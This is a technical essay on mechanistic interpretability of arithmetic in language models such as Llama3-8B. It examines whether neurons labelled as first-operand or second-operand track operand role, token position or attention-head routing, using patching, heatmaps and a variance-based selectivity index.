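# Position Confounds When Attributing Operand Roles to Individual Neurons

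## Operands, positions and neurons in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because each problem has one right answer and researchers can vary the numbers at will. In a typical experiment, they give a language model prompts such as "226 - 68 =", record the activations of individual neurons, and find that some vary mainly with the first number and others mainly with the second. They tend to call these "first-operand" and "second-operand" neurons, where an operand is a number that an operation acts on.

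The label doesn't specify what the neuron depends on. In this prompt, 226 is the minuend (the number subtracted from), but it also comes first, is three tokens before the end, and may be copied by a particular component of the model to the position where the answer forms. The same is true of the minuend in every prompt of this form. When two variables always vary together, each confounds the other, and we can't tell from the data which one matters. Judging the extent of the problem requires an account of how a number in the prompt affects a neuron.

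### How a number reaches a neuron

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or signs. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses only numbers that the models' tokenizers keep whole, so its running example, "226 - 68 =", has four tokens: "226", "-", "68" and "=". The model predicts the answer, 158, from what it has computed at the final token, "=".

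A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector per token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its results to it and leaves the rest in place. Following Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a normalisation step as they do, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

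The attention term moves information between tokens. The MLP term (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately.

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The token at position $i$ supplies a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, and each token $j$ supplies a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The head compares the query with every key by a dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. It then adds to the stream at position $i$

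$$\Delta h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j.$$

The query and key determine where the head takes information from, while the value and output determine what information it carries. These can depend on different properties of a token. For example, a head might select "226" because of its position but carry only its numerical value.

The limit $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "226 - 68 =", the minus sign comes after "226", so nothing in the stream at "226" can mark it as a minuend rather than, say, an addend. In "subtract 68 from 226", the word "subtract" comes first, so the model could in principle mark each number's role at that number's position. In both cases, the final token can receive information from the whole prompt.

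An MLP neuron is one number inside the MLP. In the simple version of the block, neuron $n$ has an activation $\sigma(w_n \cdot h)$, where $w_n$ is a vector of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The Llama 3 models multiply two such projections together, but Nikankin and colleagues still treat the product as one neuron's activation. They measure it at the final token, which is "=" in every prompt. The MLP takes input only from that position, so any information about 226 or 68 in a neuron's activation must have arrived through attention heads in the neuron's layer or an earlier one.

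We call a neuron an *operand neuron* if its activation at the final token varies mainly with one operand. We use the term only to describe the recorded activation, whatever causes it to vary this way.

### How the model represents position

Without some further signal, attention would have only the causal mask to tell it about order. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) contrasts two families of remedy. Absolute encodings give each position its own signal, typically a vector that the model adds to the token's embedding at the bottom of the stream. Position is then part of $h$, and any later component can use it, MLP neurons included. Relative encodings put the information into the attention computation instead, and the predominant method of this kind is rotary encoding. It rotates the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$. If $R_i$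 stands for the rotation at position $i$, the score $s_{ij}$ that goes into the softmax is, up to a constant factor,

$$s_{ij} = (R_i\, q_i) \cdot (R_j\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j),$$

so the score depends on the two positions only through their difference. A head can therefore learn to attend "three tokens back" whatever the length of the prompt. Llama3-8B applies position only within attention, and Nikankin and colleagues conclude that token position cannot affect the activations of its first MLP.

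Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that absolute position affects attention in a rotary model by two routes. The first is the softmax, which divides by a sum over all the tokens that the mask allows, and that sum has more terms at later positions. The second is the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is a fixed function of its own embedding, and later heads use it as a reference point. To measure the effect, they calculated how much of the variance in a head's attention scores absolute position explains beyond what relative offset can explain. The largest value for any head was 0.05 in a Llama model, 0.11 in a Qwen model and 0.24 in a Mistral model.

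These figures are modest, and they come from Wikipedia text rather than arithmetic. But the leak is heavily concentrated in the first five positions and falls by a factor of about four over the next seven. A four-token arithmetic prompt fits entirely within those first five positions, where absolute position is most available, so rotary encoding alone does not rule out a position confound.

### The same subtraction in two word orders

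The rest of the argument uses two prompts that state the same operation, "226 - 68 =" in the standard format and "subtract 68 from 226" in the reversed format. The second prompt ends on an operand, so the table adds an equals sign to it to give both prompts the same final token. The table counts each word, number and sign as one token and ignores the start marker that some models put before the prompt.

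| Prompt | Number | Operand role | Order of mention | Position from the start | Distance from the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 = | 226 | minuend | first | 1 | 3 |
| 226 - 68 = | 68 | subtrahend | second | 3 | 1 |
| subtract 68 from 226 = | 68 | subtrahend | first | 2 | 3 |
| subtract 68 from 226 = | 226 | minuend | second | 4 | 1 |

In the standard format, any one of the last four columns determines the other three. The number at position 1 is the minuend, comes first and is three tokens from the end. The number at position 3 is the subtrahend (the number taken away), comes second and is one token from the end. A number's position and its distance from the end always add up to four. This holds for "226 - 68 =", "91 - 15 =" and every other prompt with the same template.

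The reversed format breaks only some of these links. It separates role from order of mention, since the first-mentioned number is now the subtrahend. Order of mention and distance from the final token remain confounded, because in both prompts the first-mentioned number is three tokens from the end and the second is one. Position from the start also still determines role across all four rows, with minuends at positions 1 and 4 and subtrahends at positions 2 and 3. It would be strange for a model to use a lookup table from position to role, but this pair of prompts alone does not rule it out.

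How positions should be counted depends partly on the experiment. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared symbolic expressions, Python code and word problems, which differ considerably in length. To average activations across these prompts, they aligned them backwards from the final token, since counting from the start would have matched unrelated words.

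### Why more prompts do not help

Let $R$ be the role of a number in a prompt and $P$ its position, and suppose that $R = g(P)$ on every prompt in a dataset $D$. Then any predicted response $f(R)$ based on role equals $f(g(P))$ on $D$, which depends only on position. The role-based and position-based predictions therefore have the same errors, the same correlation with the recordings and the same heatmap. If $g$ is one-to-one, as it is in the standard format, any prediction based on position can also be written as an equivalent prediction based on role.

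For a neuron at the final token the relevant quantity is the value of a number. Write $v_{\text{min}}(x)$ for the value of the minuend in prompt $x$, $v_{\text{first}}(x)$ for the value of the first-mentioned number, and $v_1(x)$ for the value of the token at position 1. In the standard format

$$v_{\text{min}}(x) = v_{\text{first}}(x) = v_1(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

"The activation is a function of the minuend" and "the activation is a function of the first number" are then two readings of the same equation, and a larger sample can't show which is right. Nikankin and colleagues mostly draw operands from 0 to 300, which allows 45,451 subtraction prompts with a non-negative answer. A researcher who ran all of them would know the neuron's exact response to each one, but still not whether it responds to the minuend or to the first number.

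*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, between estimation error, where results vary with the sample, and non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the system equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. One of their examples has the same structure as the operand case. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that correlates with honesty also correlates with formality, and only data in which the two don't coincide can show which label is correct. For operands, such data are prompts in which $R = g(P)$ does not hold.

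### Three hypotheses about an operand neuron

Suppose a neuron is active on standard-format prompts whenever the first number is between 200 and 250, as in "226 - 68 =". There are three broad explanations.

- **The neuron follows role.** It responds to the minuend, wherever the prompt puts it. On "subtract 68 from 226 =" it should stay active, because the minuend is still 226. Such a neuron is a *role neuron*.
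- **The neuron follows order or position.** It responds to whichever number comes first, or to whichever number occupies a certain place. On the reversed prompt it should fall silent, because 68 now comes first and stands three tokens from the end. If order of mention is what counts, it is an *order neuron*.
- **The neuron takes its selectivity from a head.** It responds to values between 200 and 250 in whatever a certain attention head delivers, and in the standard format that head happens to deliver the first number. If the head delivered the other operand, the neuron would respond to that one.

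The third hypothesis is compatible with the other two, since it concerns where in the model the selectivity arises rather than what the activation tracks across prompts. An *operand head*, meaning a head that copies information about one operand to the final token, must select the token it copies from. If it attends to the minuend in both formats, a neuron that depends on it will behave as a role neuron, but if it always attends three tokens back, the same neuron with the same weights will behave as an order neuron on these two prompts. Nikankin and colleagues found separate heads for the two operands in Llama3-8B, so this explanation is plausible.

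In a weak sense the third hypothesis must be true, since operand information can reach the final token only through attention. The stronger version worth testing is that the neuron's own weights contribute a preference for certain numbers but not for one operand over the other. A neuron that combined the outputs of several heads with information about the operator to compute which number was the minuend would contradict this version.

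A *positional neuron* has an activation that depends on a token's position, not on which token is there. In the standard format the final token is always at position 4, so a purely positional neuron would have the same activation there on every prompt, and nobody would mistake it for an operand neuron. The position hypothesis above is different because it concerns the *value* of the number at a certain position.

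### Patching, and the advantage of subtraction

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a component affects the answer, which recordings alone cannot show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. One runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a destination prompt with a chosen activation replaced by the saved one, and looks at how the output changes. Suppose the source is "226 - 31 =" and the destination is "226 - 68 =". If patching a component moves the answer from 158 towards 195, that component carries information about the second number. The method traces only the difference between the two prompts. Here the difference is a number that is at once the subtrahend, the second-mentioned operand and the token before the equals sign, so role and position remain confounded. Nikankin and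 colleagues patch from random prompts such as "21 + 17 =", which change both operands and possibly the operator. This is suitable for finding important components, but it provides little evidence about which operand a component serves.

The choice of operation also matters. Addition is commutative, so 226 + 68 and 68 + 226 both equal 294. If a model confused its two operands, or a patch exchanged them completely, the answer would stay the same and the experiment would not detect the exchange. The two numbers in a sum differ in position but not in role. In subtraction, the same exchange produces a visible error, changing 158 to -158. It does so in integer division too, where 226 ÷ 68 gives 3 and 68 ÷ 226 gives 0. A correct sum is also not evidence that the model processes both operands in the same way. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that gemma-2-2b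 uses different circuits for addition depending on whether the first or the second number has more digits.

Subtraction adds another confound, between the minuend and the larger number. Nikankin and colleagues exclude prompts with negative results because those answers take more than one token. In the remaining prompts, the minuend is never smaller than the subtrahend, so a neuron that followed the larger number would look just like one that followed the minuend. Reversing the word order does not help, because 226 is both the larger number and the minuend in either format. Prompts such as "68 - 226 =" would separate the two, but *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that pretrained models struggle to generate correct answers when the result is negative, and studies of this kind usually keep only the prompts that the model gets right. In principle, integer division avoids this problem,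 because dividing a smaller number by a larger one gives 0, which is a single token. However, with operands from 0 to 300, half of all possible divisions then have 0 as their answer.

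## How neurons get labelled as first-operand or second-operand neurons

Nikankin and colleagues label neurons in two steps. They first look for the neurons that affect the model's answer. They then compare the inputs that activate each neuron with a list of simple numerical rules, some of which refer to the first or second operand. The operand labels come only from this second step, which is purely correlational.

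### Ranking neurons by patching

To rank neurons for subtraction, they patch one neuron at a time at the final token, for example from "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =". Let $r$ be the answer to the destination prompt (158) and $r'$ the answer to the source prompt (38), and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The neuron's effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1.$$

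If a patch halved the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubled the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, both ratios would equal 2 and $E$ would equal 1. Patching a single neuron usually has a much smaller effect.

They average the effect over many prompts and keep the top 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers of Llama3-8B (3,200 in total, roughly 1.5% of those available). They start at layer 16 because it is the first where a simple classifier can read the answer from the final token. Patching whole components in the same way also identified the attention heads that copy the operands to that token. They rank neurons separately for each operator because the important neurons differ. On average, two operators share 54% of the neurons in their combined set.

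The ranking seems to find neurons that the model depends on. *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure for addition and kept only 320 neurons in total. Zeroing them reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no noticeable effect.

### Drawing the heatmap

For each top neuron, Nikankin and colleagues record the activation at "=" for pairs of operands between 0 and 300, which means 90,601 prompts for addition. They plot the activations as a heatmap, with the first operand on the vertical axis, the second on the horizontal axis, and colour showing activation strength.

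Many of these heatmaps are easy to read. A neuron that depends only on the first operand produces horizontal stripes, and one that depends only on the second produces vertical stripes. A neuron that depends on the operands' sum or difference produces diagonal stripes, because pairs with the same sum or difference lie along a diagonal.

The axis names come from the prompt template, "op1 ∘ op2 =", so "op1" means the number before the operator. Nikankin and colleagues do not claim that their op1 neurons recognise minuends. Anyone who calls a neuron a "minuend neuron" because its subtraction heatmap has a horizontal stripe is adding that assumption.

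### Matching the heatmap to a rule

Nikankin and colleagues looked through the heatmaps by hand, wrote down the kinds of pattern they saw, and then automated the matching. Three kinds of rule can apply to either operand or to the result:

- Range rules, such as "the first operand is between 0 and 100". For addition, subtraction and multiplication the ranges are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide, and they may overlap.
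- Modulo rules, such as "the second operand leaves remainder 2 on division by 5". The divisors are 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15.
- Digit-pattern rules, which fix one or more of a number's three digits. "1.2" means a 1 in the hundreds place, a 2 in the units place and anything in between.

There are two further rules, one for identical operands and one for neurons that promote a few unrelated answers in division.

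Let $D_H$ be the set of prompts that satisfy rule $H$, and let $k$ be the size of that set. The algorithm takes the $k$ prompts on which neuron $n$ is most active, $T_k(n)$, and computes

$$\text{score}(n, H) = \frac{|T_k(n) \cap D_H|}{k}.$$

A neuron gets the label if its score is at least 0.6. These labels have no ground truth, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by manually estimating false positives and false negatives.

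Neuron 360 in layer 16, for example, is labelled a second-operand neuron. For subtraction, it matches the digit pattern "..8" on the second operand, which means it tends to be active when the number after the minus sign ends in 8, as in "226 - 68 =". Of the 45,451 subtraction prompts with a non-negative answer, 4,440 fit this pattern. The neuron gets the label if at least 2,664 of the 4,440 prompts that activate it most strongly fit the pattern. For a neuron unrelated to the pattern, about 434 would. Neuron 10704 in layer 17 is labelled a first-operand neuron because, for division, it matches first operands that end in 0 or in 50.

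Neuron 360's effect on the answer is less clear. To see which answers a neuron promotes, Nikankin and colleagues use the logit lens, which projects the neuron's output vector onto the model's vocabulary. The top numbers for neuron 360 are 369, 271, 761, 762 and 522, which have no obvious connection to a second operand ending in 8. Nikankin and colleagues call this an *indirect heuristic*, in which the activation depends on a single operand and the output vector often encodes something for later layers to process rather than the answer itself. In a *direct heuristic*, the activation depends on both operands and the output vector promotes the corresponding answers. For example, neuron 9208 in layer 31 matches sums between 240 and 270, and its top numbers are 254, 255, 253 and 256.

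For a direct heuristic, the algorithm multiplies a neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer, then looks for the rule in the product. For an operand rule, it uses only the raw activation. A first-operand or second-operand label therefore describes when the neuron is active, and the algorithm does not check what the neuron contributes.

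### How much the labels cover

This procedure assigned at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons. Du and colleagues tried the same matching with the list cut down to rules about single digits of the result, with no ranges and no operands, and it labelled only 66 of their 320 neurons, or about a fifth. They take this as a sign that a neuron's strongest activations give an incomplete picture of what it does, but I expect much of the shortfall comes from the shorter list. Their view has some support, since a linear classifier that used all 320 activations could identify each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy.

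Operand labels are a minority. Naganna and colleagues, who reuse the method on code and word problems, counted the labels on neurons that all formats share. For ordinary addition prompts in Llama-3-8B, they found 1,813 labels for properties of the result and 406 for properties of a single operand. Their count combines the two operands, so it does not show how many labels were for each.

A neuron can also have labels for both operands. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 matches "remainder 2 on division by 5" for the first operand and for the second. This is possible because the algorithm scores each rule separately and never compares the operands. Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on the sum and falls steadily as the sum rises. For the rule "first operand between 0 and 100", $k$ is 30,401, and the 30,401 prompts that activate the neuron most are those with sums up to about 245. About 65% of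 them have a first operand of 100 or less, so the neuron passes the threshold for this rule and, by symmetry, for the same rule on the second operand.

The 0.6 threshold is also much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to a rule scores, on average, the share of all prompts that satisfy the rule. This average is about 0.1 for a rule about one final digit but 0.5 for "the first operand is even", only 0.1 below the threshold.

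### What the ablations support

To test the labels, Nikankin and colleagues took each heuristic in turn, set the activations of all its neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the heuristic's rule and 100 that do not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others.

They give two reasons why the model still gets most of these prompts right. Some neurons do not activate on prompts that satisfy their rule, and each answer depends on several heuristics, so the others can compensate. In a second experiment, they therefore took each prompt separately and removed the best-matching neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

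I think this is good evidence that the numerical part of a label is right. If the "..8" neurons had nothing to do with numbers ending in 8, removing them should not hurt performance more on prompts with such numbers in the right place than on other prompts.

The ablation result is not evidence about *why* that position matters. Testing the "..8" rule for the second operand requires a set of prompts that satisfy it. Because every prompt has the same four-token format, "the subtrahend ends in 8", "the second-mentioned number ends in 8" and "the token before the equals sign ends in 8" all pick out the same set. The ablation therefore removes the same neurons and does the same damage under each description, so even a total collapse in accuracy, instead of a 29-point drop, would not have shown which description is right.

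Using prompts that differ in only one operand does not remove the problem either. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used such prompts to test groups of neurons that might each handle one digit place of the answer. For example, they ran "123 + 456 =" with the hundreds group's activations from "123 + 562 =". If the group handles only hundreds, the answer should change from 579 to 679, not to 685. In Llama3-8B, the probability of such mixed answers rose by 46 percentage points for the hundreds group, and the results were very similar when the first operand changed instead. These results are evidence about which digit place the group handles, but not about whether its neurons are first-operand or second-operand neurons.

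### A selectivity index

Since the overlap score does not compare the operands, it is useful to have a number that does. A simple choice is the share of a neuron's variance that each operand explains alone. Let $a(x_1, x_2)$ be the activation for first operand $x_1$ and second operand $x_2$, on a grid that contains every pair once. Then

$$S_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_1]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x_2]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}.$$

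$S_1$ is the variance of the average activations of the heatmap's rows, divided by the variance of all its cells. $S_2$ is the same ratio for columns. The remaining variance depends on the combination of the two numbers.

Here is a small grid with made-up activations, purely as an illustration:

| First operand | Second = 58 | Second = 68 | Second = 78 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
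| 216 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 226 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Column mean | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The nine activations have a variance of 9.33. The row means have a variance of 8 and the column means 0.67, so $S_1 = 0.86$ and $S_2 = 0.07$, with 0.07 left over. This would be a first-operand neuron.

The neuron that tracked the sum and received both operand labels would have $S_1 = S_2 = 0.5$ on a full grid. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 8 would score about zero on both, because about a tenth of the second numbers give such a sum whatever the first number is. There is no natural cutoff for an operand neuron, so any study that uses the index should report both values. Like the heatmap, the index can't distinguish an operand's position from its role, since its values would be the same if the table were labelled "minuend" instead of "first operand".

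Baeumel and colleagues use a related measure, the Fisher score, which in its usual form divides the variance between groups of prompts by the variance within them. When prompts are grouped by the value of one operand, this ratio equals $S/(1-S)$, which is 6 for the first operand in the grid above and 0.08 for the second. Baeumel and colleagues group prompts by pairs of digits, such as 7 and 1 in the units place, so their scores do not distinguish the operands. In the Llama3-8B layers they studied, an average of 60% of neurons met their criteria for belonging to some digit group for addition. Such selectivity is evidently far more common than a large causal effect, which is a reason to compute the index only for neurons that patching has already identified.

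### Number size as a confound

The index assumes a full grid, which subtraction experiments usually don't have. Excluding negative answers removes half of the heatmap, so the two operands are no longer independent.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Draw a pair uniformly from the prompts with $x_1 \ge x_2$. Given $x_1$, the second number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $x_1$, so its mean is $x_1/2$, and the slope of $x_2$ on $x_1$ is 1/2. The two numbers have equal variances, because swapping $(x_1, x_2)$ for $(300 - x_2,\ 300 - x_1)$ maps the allowed pairs onto themselves. Therefore

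$$\mathrm{corr}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{sd}(x_1)}{\mathrm{sd}(x_2)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This is enough to produce wrong labels. For example, a neuron might respond only to the first number, with an activation that falls steadily as that number rises. The prompts that activate it most have small first numbers, and these prompts can only have small second numbers. The neuron scores about 0.70 for the rule "second operand between 0 and 100", so the algorithm would label it a second-operand neuron. On the full grid it would score 0.34, which is chance level.

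The larger number is a more serious problem because in these prompts it is always the first operand. The table shows the index for two hypothetical neurons, one with activation proportional to the first number and one with activation proportional to the larger number.

| Activation follows | $S_1$, no negative answers | $S_2$, no negative answers | $S_1$, full grid | $S_2$, full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
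| First number | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Larger number | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Operands can also be correlated in other operations. Du and colleagues draw addition operands from 0 to 999 but keep only sums in that range, so a large first number requires a small second one, and the correlation is -0.5. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this for addition in the Llama models by limiting operands to 300, so no sum can exceed 600. Baeumel and colleagues require positive three-digit answers and also rule out carrying in every digit place. In subtraction, this makes each digit of the first number at least as large as the corresponding digit of the second, so the confound recurs within every place.

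Recording the neuron on the full grid, including prompts such as "68 - 226 =", solves this problem. The negative answers span several tokens, which is a problem for patching, where the effect depends on the probability of one answer token, but not for a recording at the equals sign. If a neuron follows first numbers between 200 and 250, its horizontal stripe should continue across the diagonal of the heatmap. If it follows the larger number, the stripe should become vertical at the diagonal. A simpler option is to draw first operands from 151 to 300 and second operands from 0 to 150, which makes the two independent without any negative answers. But the first number is still always the larger one, so this removes the correlation without showing whether the neuron follows the first number or the larger one.

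Models are bad at subtractions with negative answers, and a neuron's behaviour on prompts that the model gets wrong may not tell us much. However, *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* reports that pretrained models often produce the right magnitude but leave out the minus sign, and that a classifier can still tell from their hidden states whether the answer should be negative. So the model has not simply lost track of the order of the numbers. A stripe that continues straight across the diagonal would be strong evidence against the larger-number explanation. It would be harder to interpret a stripe that stops at the diagonal, because the correct next token beyond that point is a minus sign, and the neuron may only take part when the model is about to write a number.

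## How attention heads carry the operands to the final token

The recordings and patches described so far start at the equals sign, where attention has already brought information about 226 and 68. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) was an early attempt to trace how that information gets there, mainly in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. It uses causal mediation analysis, which treats the model as a causal graph from the prompt to the answer. Each attention or MLP output is a possible mediator, a step through which the numbers affect the answer.

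They patched one output at a time between two questions that differed only in their operands, and scored the effect with the measure $E$ that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. At the final token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. This would make sense if attention brought the operands to the final token and the MLPs computed the answer there, but also if the model had already computed the answer at earlier tokens and attention only delivered it.

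To tell these apart, they repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that had different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component's output encodes only the answer, replacing it should change nothing, because both runs encode 32. If it encodes operands, the patched model has a mixture of numbers from two different sums, and the answer should suffer. With a single answer $r$, the measure becomes

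$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

which is zero if the patch leaves the probability of $r$ unchanged and positive if it moves it in either direction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4, for example, gives 0.25.

When the answer was held fixed, the MLPs in the later half of the network lost most of their effect at the final token. In GPT-J, their share of the total MLP effect (on a log scale) fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, and the other three models showed similar falls. The effect of attention had roughly the same profile across layers in both experiments, peaking at layer 13. So attention seems to bring operands to the final token rather than a finished answer.

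However, both operands change in every pair of prompts, and Stolfo and colleagues patched the output of a whole attention layer, which they list as a limitation. Their experiment can't show whether the same heads carry both operands or separate heads carry each one.

### Three heads in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues patched the attention heads of Llama3-8B one at a time. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, both numbered from zero, so L16H21 is head 21 in layer 16. For addition, subtraction and division, they found that six of the 1,024 heads, together with the MLPs, account for about 97% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 90%.

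Three heads belong to the circuits for all four operations. At the final token, L16H21 attends to the first operand, L15H13 to the second, and L2H2 to the operator. The first two are operand heads, as defined earlier.

By layer 15, the vector at "68" could contain more than the number itself. Earlier heads could have added that it follows a minus sign, or that another number came before it. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed, for each of the three heads, all the earlier attention that moves information into the token that head attends to. The circuit's performance did not change, and they conclude that each head copies information only about that token.

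This result is nearly automatic for L16H21, because nothing comes before the first number except perhaps a start marker. The result for L15H13 is more informative. The ablation shows only that the model doesn't need extra information at "68"; such information may still be there. But if the model can work with 68 alone, the copied content doesn't have to mark it as the subtrahend, or even as the second number. The distinction between the operands then comes from which head carries each one. Each head has its own value and output matrices, so L15H13 and L16H21 would generally write the same number into the residual stream in different directions.

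### From heads to operand neurons

This is enough to produce first-operand and second-operand neurons. Let $w$ be the neuron's input weights, $z_j$ the vector at token $j$ and $\alpha_j^h$ the attention weight that head $h$ gives to that token. Define the neuron's reading of the token through the head as

$$\rho_h(z_j) = w \cdot W_O^h W_V^h z_j,$$

which is a single number. The neuron's total input is then

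$$u = c + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_j^h\, \rho_h(z_j),$$

where the sum covers the operand heads and $c$ stands for everything else in the stream.

Suppose that one head brought both operands, $a$ and $b$, with an attention weight of 1/2 on each, and that each token's vector depends only on the number there. Then

$$u = c + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(b).$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves $u$ unchanged for any neuron weights. The heatmap is therefore symmetric about its diagonal and $S_1 = S_2$, so a neuron that depends only on this head cannot be selective for one operand.

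If the head attends more to one operand, the selectivity indices of $u$ quickly become unequal. With weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, their ratio on a full grid is $\alpha^2 : (1-\alpha)^2$. A head that gives 75% of its attention to the first operand and 25% to the second therefore produces $S_1 = 0.90$ and $S_2 = 0.10$, and most people would call $u$ a first-operand neuron.

Now suppose that one head attends only to the first operand and another only to the second, as L16H21 and L15H13 nearly do. Then

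$$u = c + \rho_1(a) + \rho_2(b) = g_1(a) + g_2(b),$$

with the constant absorbed into either function. If the neuron's weights line up with the directions in which the first head writes, and are almost orthogonal to those of the second, $g_2$ is nearly flat and the heatmap has horizontal stripes. The neuron gets a first-operand label although it computes nothing about roles. Its weights do favour one operand, but only because they favour one head's output, and the head's attention determines which operand that is.

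Here is a toy example. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is between 200 and 250 and 0 otherwise, and let the neuron's activation be $u$ if $u$ is positive and 0 if not. Set $c = -1$. The columns show four arrangements:

- **One shared head.** It attends equally to both operands and the neuron reads it with strength 4, so $u = 2f(a) + 2f(b) - 1$.
- **Two heads, one read.** The neuron reads the first operand's head with strength 4 and ignores the other, so $u = 4f(a) - 1$.
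- **Attention exchanged.** The neuron has the same weights, but the two heads attend to each other's operands, so $u = 4f(b) - 1$.
- **Two heads, both read.** The neuron reads both heads with strength 4, so $u = 4f(a) + 4f(b) - 1$.

| Prompt | One shared head | Two heads, one read | Attention exchanged | Two heads, both read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 = | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 68 - 226 = | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
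| 226 - 210 = | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 91 - 15 = | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a neuron reads only one of the two heads ("two heads, one read"), it is a first-operand neuron. Swapping what the heads attend to ("attention exchanged") makes it a second-operand neuron, even though its weights haven't changed. When it reads both heads ("two heads, both read"), its response is symmetric in the operands again, so separate heads make operand-specific neurons possible but don't guarantee them.

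This also explains why operand neurons appear in addition, where the two numbers have the same role. The same two heads carry the operands in both addition and subtraction, so the operands arrive in different directions even when their order doesn't matter. A model that only had to add could do without this distinction. Chang, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, construct transformer weights that produce the same hidden state when the numbers in a sum are reordered. They note that a model trained only on such sums could achieve this trivially by ignoring position, so they add operations in which order matters to their training data. Subtraction requires a model to distinguish the two operands, and in Llama3-8B separate heads can provide that distinction.

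Some evidence suggests that attention outputs already contain patterns like those found in neurons. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, made of about 32,000 small heads that each write in only one direction. Each head's activation is a sum over source tokens of the attention weight times a value read from that token, as in the derivation above. For "36+62=", three small heads carry information about each operand. Those for the first operand respond to numbers from 27 to 43, numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three. These patterns resemble the range and modulo rules for neurons and are already specific to one operand when they leave the attention layer. However, the replacement only imitates the original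 layer, so the original heads may not divide the work this way.

### What the simple sum leaves out

The derivation ignores layer normalisation, as do Stolfo and colleagues' equations. Before each MLP, Llama3-8B divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. The neuron's real input is therefore closer to $u/s(a,b)$, where the positive scale $s$ can depend on both operands. Dividing by $s$ can make a first-operand neuron vary slightly with the second operand, but it can't change the sign of the input, so I expect stripes to vary more in intensity than in position.

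The gated MLPs in Llama3-8B are a bigger complication. A neuron's activation there is a product,

$$\sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h),$$

and each factor has its own sum over heads. One factor could depend on the first operand and the other on the second, so even if both inputs are additive, the activation generally isn't. The two simplest cases survive. If both factors are symmetric in the operands, so is the product, and if both ignore the second operand, so does the product.

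Attention weights can also depend on the numbers, which would make $\alpha$ a function of $a$ and $b$. This matters little when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, but more when it divides its attention between tokens.

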